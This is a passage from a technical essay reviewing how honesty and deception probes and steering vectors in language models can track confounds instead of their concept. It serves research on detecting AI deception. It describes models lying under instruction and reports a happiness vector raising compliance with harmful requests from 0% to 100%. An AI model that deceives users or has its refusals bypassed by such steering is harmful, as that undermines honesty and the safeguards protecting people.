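| True and false answers after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
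| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the top two rows, from Zou and colleagues and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues respectively, use nearly the same data. Both perform well with different prompts, but with the same character prompt, one keeps most of its accuracy and the other drops below chance. The change from "untruthful" to "dishonest" may have contributed, but the probes also differ in layer and in how they were fitted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

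The score of 0.824 is evidence that the honest/untruthful vector captures more than obedience to a role, because the false answer suits the character. On the formatting test, however, the same vector scored the obedient false answer as more honest about 93% of the time. Probes trained without any honesty instruction did just as badly on that test, so the template can't be the only cause. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest a more general cause: developers train chat models to be honest, so a false statement usually also violates what the model is supposed to do.

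The probe in the bottom row is their own. Its training data include questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" that follow an instruction to always answer "No", where "Yes" still counts as honest, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because the training data include no characters.

The labels in this experiment are open to dispute. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, but a sincere flat-earther is mistaken, not lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions in a fiction. They also show that some prompts seem to change what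 a model believes, in which case an answer that contradicts the one it gave in another context may not be a lie. A vector that correctly tracks intent to deceive could therefore score badly on the characters. The formatting test involves no character, but a wrong sum in the required brackets isn't clearly an attempt to deceive either.

### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a direction can quickly stop representing what its label suggests. The researchers took yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and ran Gemma 3 27B on each with both answers filled in. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at "Yes" and "No" to separate factual from non-factual answers. "Yes" was the right answer as often as "No", so the regression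 couldn't separate them by the word alone.

They then placed a short conversation before new questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees, in suitably reversed words, and gives two wrong answers as examples. To measure the effect, Lampinen and colleagues added up a margin over all the questions:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

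The margin was clearly positive without the conversation. It shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples, so the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

The model's knowledge about sound in space probably hadn't changed. In ordinary conversation, the factual answer is also the answer a chat model is supposed to give. In opposite day, the two differ, and the direction followed the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues give much the same explanation, which is consistent with the results on obedience.

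They next added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by the facts, to get a direction that the game wouldn't affect. But this direction also reversed in other conversations, including one where the assistant discusses its own consciousness and one where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for questions about those topics changed sign, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Replaying a scripted conversation had the same effect as having the model write it. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

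These later reversals are harder to interpret. The model may have come to represent the claims as true, or the new direction may track what fits the conversation in a way that opposite day doesn't reveal. Either way, a fixed direction with a fixed threshold can give the wrong answer halfway through a conversation, even if it worked at the start.

Not every role has this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to act as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The model played the roles convincingly, but its representation of these claims changed little. The role still had some effect, since claims the person would have believed scored as less false than similar claims the person would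 have rejected. The conversations about consciousness and chakras may have had larger effects because they dealt with the very claims under test, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model an identity.

### Must the difference carry information about behaviour?

Researchers who use persona pairs can reasonably argue that the pairs capture more than an instruction. The model would continue the two prompts differently, so the difference between the activations should include information about what the model is going to do. In Clark's example, a model asked for the capital of France would say "Paris" after the honest prompt and "Berlin" after the dishonest one.

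The argument works only if the two answers differ, and sometimes they don't. In Clark's own example, a model told to pretend to be dishonest is asked whether a white lie is acceptable, and it answers that honesty is still important. The honest version also rejects the lie. In that case, the difference between the activations can't be what selects an honest answer over a dishonest one, and it may instead represent the model's resistance to the role.

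The information also doesn't have to be at the last token of a middle layer. Later layers can still attend to the word "dishonest", and Clark acknowledges that some of what matters for steering may remain at earlier tokens. In Zou and colleagues' template, the researcher supplies the statement, so the model never acts on whatever it had prepared.

Even where the answers differ, something other than dishonesty may produce "Berlin". An opposite-day game would produce it too, although everyone involved knows that the answer is wrong. A researcher could extract a second vector from "Answer correctly" and "Answer incorrectly, as part of a game" and compare it with the honest/dishonest vector. If the two were nearly the same, the honest/dishonest pair would have captured giving wrong answers on request. Whatever remained of the honest/dishonest vector after projecting out the game vector would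 be a better candidate for dishonesty, although it would still contain the other differences between the words "honest" and "dishonest".

Luikham's experiment also tested the last token of the prompt, the position Clark uses. At that token, the cosine similarity between the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception was only 0.05 for made-up answers and 0.01 for omissions, compared with about 0.5 and 0.4 during the response. A probe trained on uninstructed deception was 53% accurate there, barely better than guessing. An instruction to lie is already in the prompt by then, but without one the model may not yet have settled on a lie. Vectors from the same token still steered the model best, even in scenarios without an instruction, so they contain information about behaviour, as Clark's argument predicts. But the argument gives no reason to expect the same direction to appear before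 an uninstructed lie, and it was mostly absent in this model.

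## Does successful steering show that the vector encodes the concept?

Successful steering, such as that of Luikham's vectors, shows that something in the vector affects what the model writes, but that something may be a confound. Researchers often treat steering as the best evidence that a vector encodes its concept because it shows causation rather than just correlation.

### Four tests of a concept direction

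Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of experiment for judging a direction:

- correlation, in which the researcher checks whether scores along the direction predict the concept, preferably on kinds of text that played no part in finding it;
- manipulation, in which the researcher adds or subtracts the vector and compares the model's behaviour with a baseline;
- termination, in which the researcher deletes the direction from the activations and measures how much performance drops. Neuroscientists study brain lesions for the same reason, to find out whether a part is necessary;
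- and recovery, in which the researcher deletes the concept completely, puts back only the part along the direction, and checks whether performance returns. This tests whether the direction is sufficient, much as geneticists restore a missing gene to see whether an organism recovers.

They recommend combining the tests, but mostly ran the first two, including for honesty.

### "Love" minus "Hate" as a vector for utility

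For utility, Zou and colleagues also compared five ways of finding a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used pairs of short scenarios in which people had judged one scenario more pleasant than the other. The simplest method subtracted the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". PCA ran on the scenarios without the pleasantness labels. The K-means algorithm sorted the scenarios into two groups, and the direction ran from one group's average to the other's. The difference of means and logistic regression used the labels.

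The correlation test checked whether each direction could be used to identify the better scenario in a pair. For the manipulation test, the researchers cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier scored both continuations, and the vector succeeded if adding it gave the more positive one. For the termination test, they projected the direction out of the activations and measured the loss of accuracy. They did not run a recovery test.

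The love/hate vector did well at classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Logistic regression classified best but had almost no steering effect. PCA and K-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* describes nearly the same experiment, run on the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat in a research programme supervised by one of Zou's co-authors. The love/hate vector chose the better scenario about 78% of the time, compared with about 83% for logistic regression. Random directions reached about 60% rather than 50%, partly because the researchers turned every direction to point towards higher utility. The love/hate vector beat random directions by about 18 points without any training data.

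For the removal test, the researchers deleted each direction from the activations and then trained a new classifier on them. Deleting the love/hate direction made no visible difference, and neither did deleting the logistic regression direction, even though it had classified best. PCA and K-means also did poorly, unlike in the 13B model. In both experiments, then, the love/hate direction failed and the difference of means succeeded, but the other results were not shared.

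### Why a useful vector can fail the removal test

A vector can classify and steer well even if it points only roughly in the right direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and pleasant scenarios give (1, 0) and unpleasant ones (−1, 0). A vector along (1, 1) is 45 degrees off, but it still scores every pleasant scenario higher than every unpleasant one, and adding it moves activations towards the pleasant side. However, removing each activation's component along this vector leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which a new classifier can separate perfectly by checking which number is larger.

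The failure of the love/hate vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector has little to do with utility, and much stronger evidence that the activations for good and bad scenarios differ in ways the vector doesn't capture.

Passing the removal test can be equally weak evidence that a vector encodes the concept. Projecting out the difference between two groups' means leaves the groups with the same mean, so no linear classifier can do better than giving every example the same answer. The difference of means therefore always passes on the data used to compute it. In the rerun, a classifier trained on that data fell to about 50% accuracy, while one trained on a separate half of the data stayed somewhat above 50%. An honest/dishonest vector would also pass on its own prompts, because removing it removes the valence and the prefix along with the honesty.

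### What the sentiment classifier rewarded

A more basic weakness of the steering score is that a sentiment classifier checks whether the text became more positive, so a vector that contained only valence could get a perfect score. *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues, presents "Love" and "Hate" as a contrast in sentiment, while another paper treats the vector from the same two words as a utility vector.

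In the rerun's example, the model continues a story about searching the couch cushions. With positive steering, the narrator finds a $20 bill. With negative steering, the narrator finds a few crumpled receipts and a lost earring. Either valence or utility could explain the difference. The overlap does little harm here because the dataset assigns higher utility to the more pleasant scenario. An overlap with valence would be a serious flaw in an honesty vector, because a pleasant lie would score higher than an unpleasant truth.

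Emotion can confound a steering test even when the test does not mention emotion. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, while a sadness vector left it at 0%. If someone had extracted a similar vector from a pair of words about obedience, this result would have looked like excellent evidence that the vector encoded obedience.

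The rerun may have had another confound. The researchers put both words into a prompt that ended "The amount of happiness in the scenario is" and took the activations at the end of the prompt. The model is about to name an amount there, so the difference in activations could include a preference for words like "high" over words like "low". They did not test this, but a preference for particular answer words has explained other steering results.

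### Averages that hide reversed effects

Early papers on steering mostly reported the average effect over many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at each input separately. They built difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets, most of them about opinions and personality, and tested them in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they recorded the margin

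margin = score of the desired answer − score of the other answer

and measured how quickly it rose with the steering strength α. On several datasets, it fell for almost half of the questions. If the margin rises by 3 per unit of α on half of the questions and falls by 1 on the rest, the average is still a respectable rise of 1.

Much of this variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B and whether it was "Yes" or "No", not on the trait. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words before extracting the vectors, so a simple preference for one of them should have cancelled out. But the models were still easier to steer toward some of these answers than others. For corrigibility, steering worked better when the desired answer was B, and for a dataset about whether the model knows that it is a language model, it worked better when the desired answer was A. Balancing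 the examples is still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a steering effect comes from the concept.

These models are now old, but it is still worth reporting results separately for each answer format and counting the inputs on which steering shifts the output in the wrong direction.

### A vector that picks the answer label

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) describes a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mostly just changed its answer. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to herself" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailments right and all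 4,957 contradictions wrong.

Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector at layer 13 of 16 by subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes. Since the model's success depended almost entirely on which label was correct, the vector almost certainly included the difference between the labels. Applying it only to contradictions raised accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Applying the vector to 500 entailments reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. In all 298 errors, the model answered "contradiction". A real improvement in reasoning should not have lowered accuracy on these questions.

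Two further checks support the paper's explanation. The first replaced the vector with a constant bonus for the target label, which gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests (50%, 29% and 46%). The second found that the vector had its full effect when added only at the final label, and no effect when added only while the model was writing out its reasoning.

The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. It states that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but its results table lists 100% accuracy on the full dataset for strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the main tests. If the table is right, weaker steering would have solved the task, and the collapse would be partly due to steering too strongly. The check on timing would still suggest that the vector acts on the label rather than the reasoning.

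Extracting a vector with the honesty template reduces this problem, because the prompts contain statements rather than answer labels, but the problem can return when researchers test the vector. In Clark's white-lie example, steering towards honesty makes the model answer "No" and steering towards dishonesty makes it answer "Yes". A vector that only favoured "No" would also pass this test. The test set therefore needs about as many questions with the honest answer "Yes" as with the honest answer "No".

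### Different vectors, similar behaviour

Even if steering works for the right reason, it may not identify the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small pushes, where the effect on the model's output scores is roughly linear:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J says how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If some vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then

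J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, 7) then produce the same behaviour, although their cosine similarity is only 0.68.

The algebra is correct, but J differs from prompt to prompt, so n would have to have no effect on any of them. Whether real models have many such directions is an empirical question. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number from how activations varied over 200 prompts. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions this method would always find thousands of apparently unused ones. They also acknowledge that later layers may still respond to a direction in which activations don't vary.

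Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including truthfulness and sentiment. They added a random orthogonal vector to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by convention.

The classifiers may have missed the changes. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the models' next-token scores, using random vectors the same length as the steering vector. The added vector changed these scores 85 to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as much in Llama.

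They argue that the effect was still smaller than that of replacing the steering vector with a random one, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another. If the two are equally long and at right angles, the total change is √2 times as long as either, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the added vector had no special effect. The ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

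They also compared the difference-of-means vector with a PCA vector for the same trait. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the classifier scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations, even for Llama's two sentiment vectors, which pointed in largely opposite directions. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, and the comparison includes no score for unsteered text to check this.

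So the experiments show that coarse behavioural scores can fail to distinguish quite different vectors. They don't establish that most of the activation space is inert. The weaker result is enough to cause trouble for word pairs, particularly when researchers use one vector for both steering and reading. Let v = C + F, where C is the honesty direction and F is a frequency component that the later layers ignore. Steering with v works exactly as well as steering with C. But the reading score is

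h · v = h · C + h · F

and the second term makes common words look more honest. Successful steering would not have given any warning of this.

### Vectors that detect a concept and steer against it

Some vectors show the opposite mismatch, detecting a concept very well but suppressing it when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) examined such vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, using individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness, corrigibility and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Each vector was the difference between a head's mean outputs for texts with and without the concept.

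Reversed vectors, which steer a model away from the intended concept, were found for all 15 combinations of model and concept. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet each increase in steering strength within the usable range made the answers less wealth-seeking. This differs from the reversed questions of Tan and colleagues because a reversed vector's average effect has the wrong sign.

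This could happen if later layers compensate for a head's output, as a thermostat does for its sensor's reading. The sensor tracks the room's temperature, but warming it by hand turns the heating off and makes the room colder. Torop and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, but they found a way to recognise reversed vectors without generating any text. Adding a normal vector usually made later heads respond as if the concept were present, and adding a reversed one made them respond as if it were absent. This difference distinguished 45 reversed vectors from 45 normal ones with 81% accuracy.

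They then took a method that steers many heads at once and flipped the sign for the heads that appeared to be reversed. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Reversed heads are therefore common enough to matter, but the 45 examples don't show how common, because they came from a search for strong cases. It is also unclear whether vectors from the residual stream, such as the usual honesty vectors, reverse in the same way, since they combine the output of many heads.

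Testing a vector with both signs and keeping the better result gives any vector two chances to steer the model as intended. A researcher can still flip an honesty vector that makes a model less honest, but should choose the sign on data separate from the test data, and choose the signs of the control vectors the same way.

### The same two words with and without training

Failed steering, like successful steering, proves less than it seems to. Clark tested two vectors on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with some other value: the plain honest/dishonest difference vector and the add-on trained from the same two words.

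During training, the add-on has to push activations one way along the honest/dishonest axis at a setting of +1 and the opposite way at −1. Two constraints rule out useless ways of doing this. The first limits how far next-token probabilities may move, so that the text stays fluent. The second requires the model's preference between two continuations to shift in opposite directions at the two settings. Training doesn't use answers labeled as honest, but Clark needs a small validation set afterwards to find out which setting is the honest one.

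The score, called Steering F1, rewards a method for moving the model's choices in opposite directions at the two settings. The difference vector failed entirely. The results for the add-on were:

| Model | Trained add-on compared with prompting |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 6.9 times the score |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.5 times the score |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 against 0 |

The scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points within each set of three runs that differed only in their random starting point. Clark had to try different runs to get the results for the two larger models, so those results are probably optimistic.

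The word pair may still contain information about honesty even though the difference vector failed, because the add-on got its axis from the same two words. Clark's explanation is that subtraction finds directions that separate the two prompts but don't necessarily control the model. Difference vectors may also do better on easier tests. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues gained 2.7 points in the 7B model and 2.9 in the 13B model by using a plain difference between the activations for the truthful and untruthful prompts.

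The success of the add-on doesn't show that the difference between the two words encodes honesty. Training could just as well have relied on approval or a willingness to play the assigned role. The dilemmas partly control for valence, because a vector for pleasantness should favour the lie when honesty means hurting a friend. They control less well for a general preference for answers that sound principled.

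To test whether the steering is specific to honesty, one could train the same add-on on "kind" and "cruel", and again on "tall" and "short", then test both versions on the honesty dilemmas. If "kind" and "cruel" did about as well as "honest" and "dishonest", that would suggest the add-on steers towards approved behaviour in general rather than honesty specifically.

### What each test can rule out

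The four tests exclude different explanations, and a confound can survive all of them:

| Test | A good result rules out | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, on new kinds of text | a direction that only recognises its own prompts | a property that accompanies the concept in the new texts too |
| Manipulation | a direction that the model ignores | any confound that affects the score, including a preference for an answer label |
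| Termination | a direction that the task can do without | a confound that the task also relies on, or a difference of means tested on its own data |
| Recovery | a direction that needs others to be of any use | a confound that is enough to do the task as scored |

To check the remaining explanations, the researcher builds and tests control vectors in the same way as the honesty vector. Supporting a claim about honesty requires at least four kinds of control vector.

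Steering with random vectors of the same length tests whether any vector of that size would have a similar effect. This baseline is easy to beat because activations hardly vary along most random directions. Random combinations of real activations are a fairer comparison.

Researchers can shuffle the labels to see what the extraction procedure produces without a consistent contrast. They swap "honest" and "dishonest" in a random half of the prompt pairs and extract the vector again. The new vector should contain little besides noise, but rescaling it to full length magnifies that noise. That may be why a shuffled vector in Yuan and Vlachos's study still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction", while random vectors had no effect. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the shuffled vector's effect to the near-perfect link between success and label. A single shuffled vector can point either way by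 chance, so the test needs many shuffles.

Valence needs two vectors because pleasantness and approval are different. "A cheerful person" and "a miserable person" differ mainly in pleasantness, while "a kind person" and "a cruel person" also differ in approval. Both pairs fit the honesty template.

Pairs of unrelated antonyms can control for the remaining confounds. Steering with "a tall person" and "a short person" shows the effect of assigning any pair of opposite roles, and using "a tidy person" and "an untidy person" also includes the effect of a negative prefix. For questions with fixed answers, the researcher should also try adding a bonus directly to one answer's score, as Yuan and Vlachos did.

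Each control should get the same search over layers, strengths and signs as the honesty vector. Suppose that the honesty vector then raises the share of truthful answers by 12 points, and the controls by these amounts:

| Control vector | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Random | 1 |
| Shuffled labels | 1 |
| Tall / short | 2 |
| Tidy / untidy | 4 |
| Cheerful / miserable | 5 |
| Kind / cruel | 10 |

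The honesty vector looks clearly successful compared with the random vectors, but its advantage over the vector from "kind" and "cruel" is only 2 points, which could easily disappear with another set of questions.

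## How can word pairs and vectors be controlled for confounds?

Testing control vectors, such as one from "kind" and "cruel", can expose a confound but doesn't remove it. A researcher can remove it before extraction by choosing prompts in which it cancels out, or afterwards by subtracting it from the vector. Choosing the prompts is safer because subtraction works only if the researcher knows the confound's direction.

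A confound is easy to cancel when a separate word expresses it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction for an image generator, built from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Steering with it changed people's gender as well as their age. Adding "a young man" and "an old woman" puts each gender on both sides, which removes gender from the difference of means. Confounds in an honesty direction are harder to cancel, because valence, frequency and the prefix are properties of the words "honest" and "dishonest" themselves.

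### A balanced set of honesty pairs

The prefix is a good confound to control first, because length, frequency and token count tend to change with it. A pair with the prefix on the honest word can reverse all these differences at once. The following table uses invented numbers to show each difference, calculated as the honest word's value minus the dishonest word's. A real study would take valence and frequency from published norms and count tokens with the model's tokenizer.

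| Pair | Valence (1–9 scale) | Negative prefix | Log₁₀ frequency | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest / dishonest | +5 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| incorruptible / corrupt | +4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs are enough to balance everything except valence, which remains because "incorruptible" is a compliment and "corrupt" an accusation. To cancel valence, the researcher needs pairs in which the honest word is less flattering, such as "blunt" and "tactful", "blunt" and "charming", or "harsh" and "flattering". If each of these pairs differs only in valence, by −3, adding all three brings the total valence difference to 5 + 4 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 0.

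But tactful people don't have to lie. Suppose the three new pairs contain only a third as much of the honesty contrast as the first two. The average over all five then contains (1 + 1 + 3 × ⅓)/5, or 60%, of the original contrast. It also has a new confound, since three of the five pairs contrast bad manners with good ones.

Other requirements also conflict, and each one added pushes the researcher towards words that are less clearly about honesty. "Honest" and "deceitful" avoid the prefix in "dishonest", but "deceitful" is still rarer than "honest". More common words would fix the frequency mismatch, but "lying" can also mean reclining, "fake" mostly describes things rather than people, and "corrupt" suggests bribery rather than lying.

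Short phrases leave more room than single adjectives. For example, a researcher could use these two contrasts:

- "a person who tells welcome truths" and "a person who tells unwelcome lies";
- "a person who tells unwelcome truths" and "a person who tells welcome lies".

Each side now contains "welcome" once and "unwelcome" once, so the prefix cancels, along with much of the difference in pleasantness. The difference between "truths" and "lies" remains, including the disapproval that "lies" expresses.

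Comparing the two contrasts also shows whether honesty or pleasantness has the larger effect, as with truth and negation. If honesty shifts the activation by C and pleasantness shifts it by V, the first difference is C + V and the second is C − V. The cosine between these differences is near 1 when pleasantness contributes little and near −1 when it has a much larger effect than honesty.

### Clue lists in place of adjectives

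Wang and colleagues automated a related design, named after the word game Hangman. Their prompts never contain the word they want a vector for. One prompt asks the model to guess a word from clues that point to "bank", and the other uses clues that point to "treasury". Both lists include "money" and "finance", which cancel out, but only the "bank" list includes "teller" and only the "treasury" list includes "bonds". The spelling and length of "bank" can't affect the prompt, but the model is about to name the word, so the activation may still reflect how common that word is.

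For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists. Four filters then discard about three quarters of them:

- a set of fixed rules rejects lists that contain either word, a near-synonym or a vague word like "thing", as well as pairs of unequal length;
- GPT-4o checks that both lists stay on one subject, fit the intended words and match in style;
- a probe checks that the model's own activations distinguish the two lists, with an AUROC of at least 0.70;
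- and a last filter removes near-duplicates.

Removing the probe filter hurt steering most, lowering the score from 1.28 to 0.84 on the scale from 0 to 2. Removing the fixed rules lowered it to 1.18, and removing GPT-4o's check lowered it to 1.11. These scores measure how well a vector steers, not how free of confounds it is. The probe filter keeps any pair of lists that the model distinguishes, even if it does so by a confound. The fixed rules and GPT-4o's check do guard against confounds, but they affected the score less.

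For honesty, Wang and colleagues chose "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" by hand as opposites and averaged the three vectors. They had to turn off the rule against near-synonyms because it rejected "truthful" as a clue for "honest". They tested the averaged vector in Llama-3.1-8B on 120 prompts with misleading claims, such as that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and on 100 prompts where agreeing or complying was appropriate. A high score means the model clearly contradicted the user, which is correct only for the misleading claims.

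| Vector | Misleading claims | Reasonable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| From multiple-choice answers | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| From clue lists | 1.54 | 0.30 |

Unlike the scores on misleading claims, those on reasonable prompts can distinguish honesty from a habit of disagreeing. The multiple-choice vector made the model quibble over whether Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. The clue-list vector caused much less quibbling, although it still raised the score from 0.12 to 0.30.

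The clues may explain the remaining disagreement. Those for honesty include negative words such as "no", "wrong" and "mistaken", while those for sycophancy include positive words such as "great" and "brilliant". This reverses the valence of the word pair, in which "honest" is positive and "dishonest" is negative. Scaling a clue vector and a word-pair vector to equal length and then averaging them might cancel some of the valence. Wang and colleagues describe their results on behaviour as preliminary.

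### Matched stories

Scherbakov and colleagues also had language models write the stories. For each of their 1,036 concept pairs, they supplied only a one- or two-sentence description of the contrast. The model invented a setup and wrote two stories from it, one for each side. They asked for ten setups for every combination of genre, language and model. With ten genres, from diaries to news reports, five languages and two models, this gives 1,000 stories per side. The 2,072,000 stories cost about $500 in total, or 48 cents per concept pair.

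They gave every concept a named opposite because baseline words can introduce confounds. For example, a vector for calm measured against a baseline of mostly negative emotions would largely capture pleasantness.

The shared setup doesn't cancel vocabulary or valence, but it could help to ask for four kinds of stories, in which a character tells a painful truth, a comforting truth, a painful lie or a comforting lie. At the same price, 1,000 stories of each kind would cost about a dollar.

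Projection removal needs more stories per vector than classification does, because it depends on the vector's exact direction. With eight stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, built from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine similarity to 0.91–0.93.

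Sampling noise explains these cosines almost exactly. Suppose that each vector is the true average difference plus independent noise, and that with N stories per side the noise has k/N times the squared length of the true difference. The expected cosine between two such vectors is then roughly

c(N) = 1 / (1 + k/N)

A cosine of 0.43 at N = 8 gives k ≈ 10.6, which predicts a cosine of 0.92 at N = 128, in the middle of the observed range.

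For N = 500, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.98, but vectors from two halves of the full set agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. Those halves kept matched stories together, whereas the two sides of the smaller samples were drawn separately. The difference suggests that matching cut the noise to about a quarter, as quadrupling the number of stories would.

Adding more stories would not remove the influence of a writer's habits on the vectors. Vectors from the two writers' stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, far lower than sampling noise alone would produce at this sample size. Each vector still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

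### Subtracting a confound from a finished vector

When a vector already exists, the researcher can apply projection removal to the vector itself instead of to activations, with a confound direction f:

v′ = v − ((v · f) / (f · f)) f

Suppose the true honesty direction is (1, 0), the valence direction is f = (0, 1), and the extracted honesty vector is v = (1, 2). Then v · f = 2 and f · f = 1, so removing the valence component gives v′ = (1, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). This raises the cosine with the true honesty direction from 0.45 to 1.

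Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a topic confound and then removed it. They built vectors for ten concepts from texts on a natural mixture of topics, then again from texts with about 90% drawn from one group of topics. The skewed texts lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Projecting out that direction raised the score to 0.583.

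The researchers knew the topic direction because they had chosen the topics. A valence direction must first be found, and a poorly chosen one removes little. For example, projecting the sentiment direction from Amazon reviews out of the average story vector would remove only 9% of the vector's squared length. For an honesty vector, a direction from a pair such as "a cheerful person" and "a miserable person" in the same template is likely to be a closer match.

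Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no confound direction. It compares the target concept with several others to find directions along which the target's activations are spread out or far from the common average, but the others' are not. It then keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. On the skewed texts, it scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on the balanced ones. For honesty, the other concepts could include kindness, courage and generosity. These are all virtues, so the method should suppress the approval they share with honesty.

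Removing several confounds one after another can bring the first one back. For example, if v = (1, 2, 3) has confounds (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), removing the first gives (0, 2, 3), and then removing the second gives (−1, 1, 3), which again has a component along the first. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) avoids this by converting the confounds into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space before subtracting. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 3). *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a placebo direction, labelled "weekday", to the list of confounds. If removing a placebo changed the results as much as removing valence does, the change from removing valence would be weak evidence about valence.

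Even a correct subtraction may not stop a side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) projected the direction for an unwanted behaviour out of the vector for a wanted one. The resulting vector still produced the wanted behaviour, but it could also produce the unwanted one. An honesty vector with no valence component could likewise make a model's answers harsher, because honest answers are sometimes harsh.

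To control for the answer-label confound, Yuan and Vlachos suggest projecting out the output vectors of the answer words, balancing successes and failures within each label, or swapping the labels in the template. Using PCA instead of the difference of means does not fix the confound, since their PCA vector lowered accuracy on entailments to 44.2%, nearly as low as the 40.4% with the difference of means.

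### When subtraction removes part of the concept

The honesty and valence directions in the example were at right angles. Suppose instead that honesty is (0.6, 0.8) and valence is still (0, 1), so that their cosine is 0.8. A vector with one part honesty and two parts valence is

v = (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 2.8)

The contaminated vector's cosine with the honesty direction is 0.91. Projecting out valence leaves (0.6, 0), whose cosine with honesty is 0.6. The projection removed the contamination, but also the 64% of honesty's squared length that lay along valence.

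To detect flattery, a researcher wants the part of the honesty direction that doesn't depend on pleasantness. But that part alone may be too weak or too unusual to have the intended effect when used for steering.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, ran into this problem with Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The vectors for angry, happy and surprised speech pointed in similar directions, and steering towards anger made the voice sound happy more often than angry. Kuli computed one direction shared by these vectors and the one for sadness, then removed half or all of it from each. These are the average probabilities that a classifier gave to the requested emotion:

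| Shared part removed | Angry | Surprised | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.647 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
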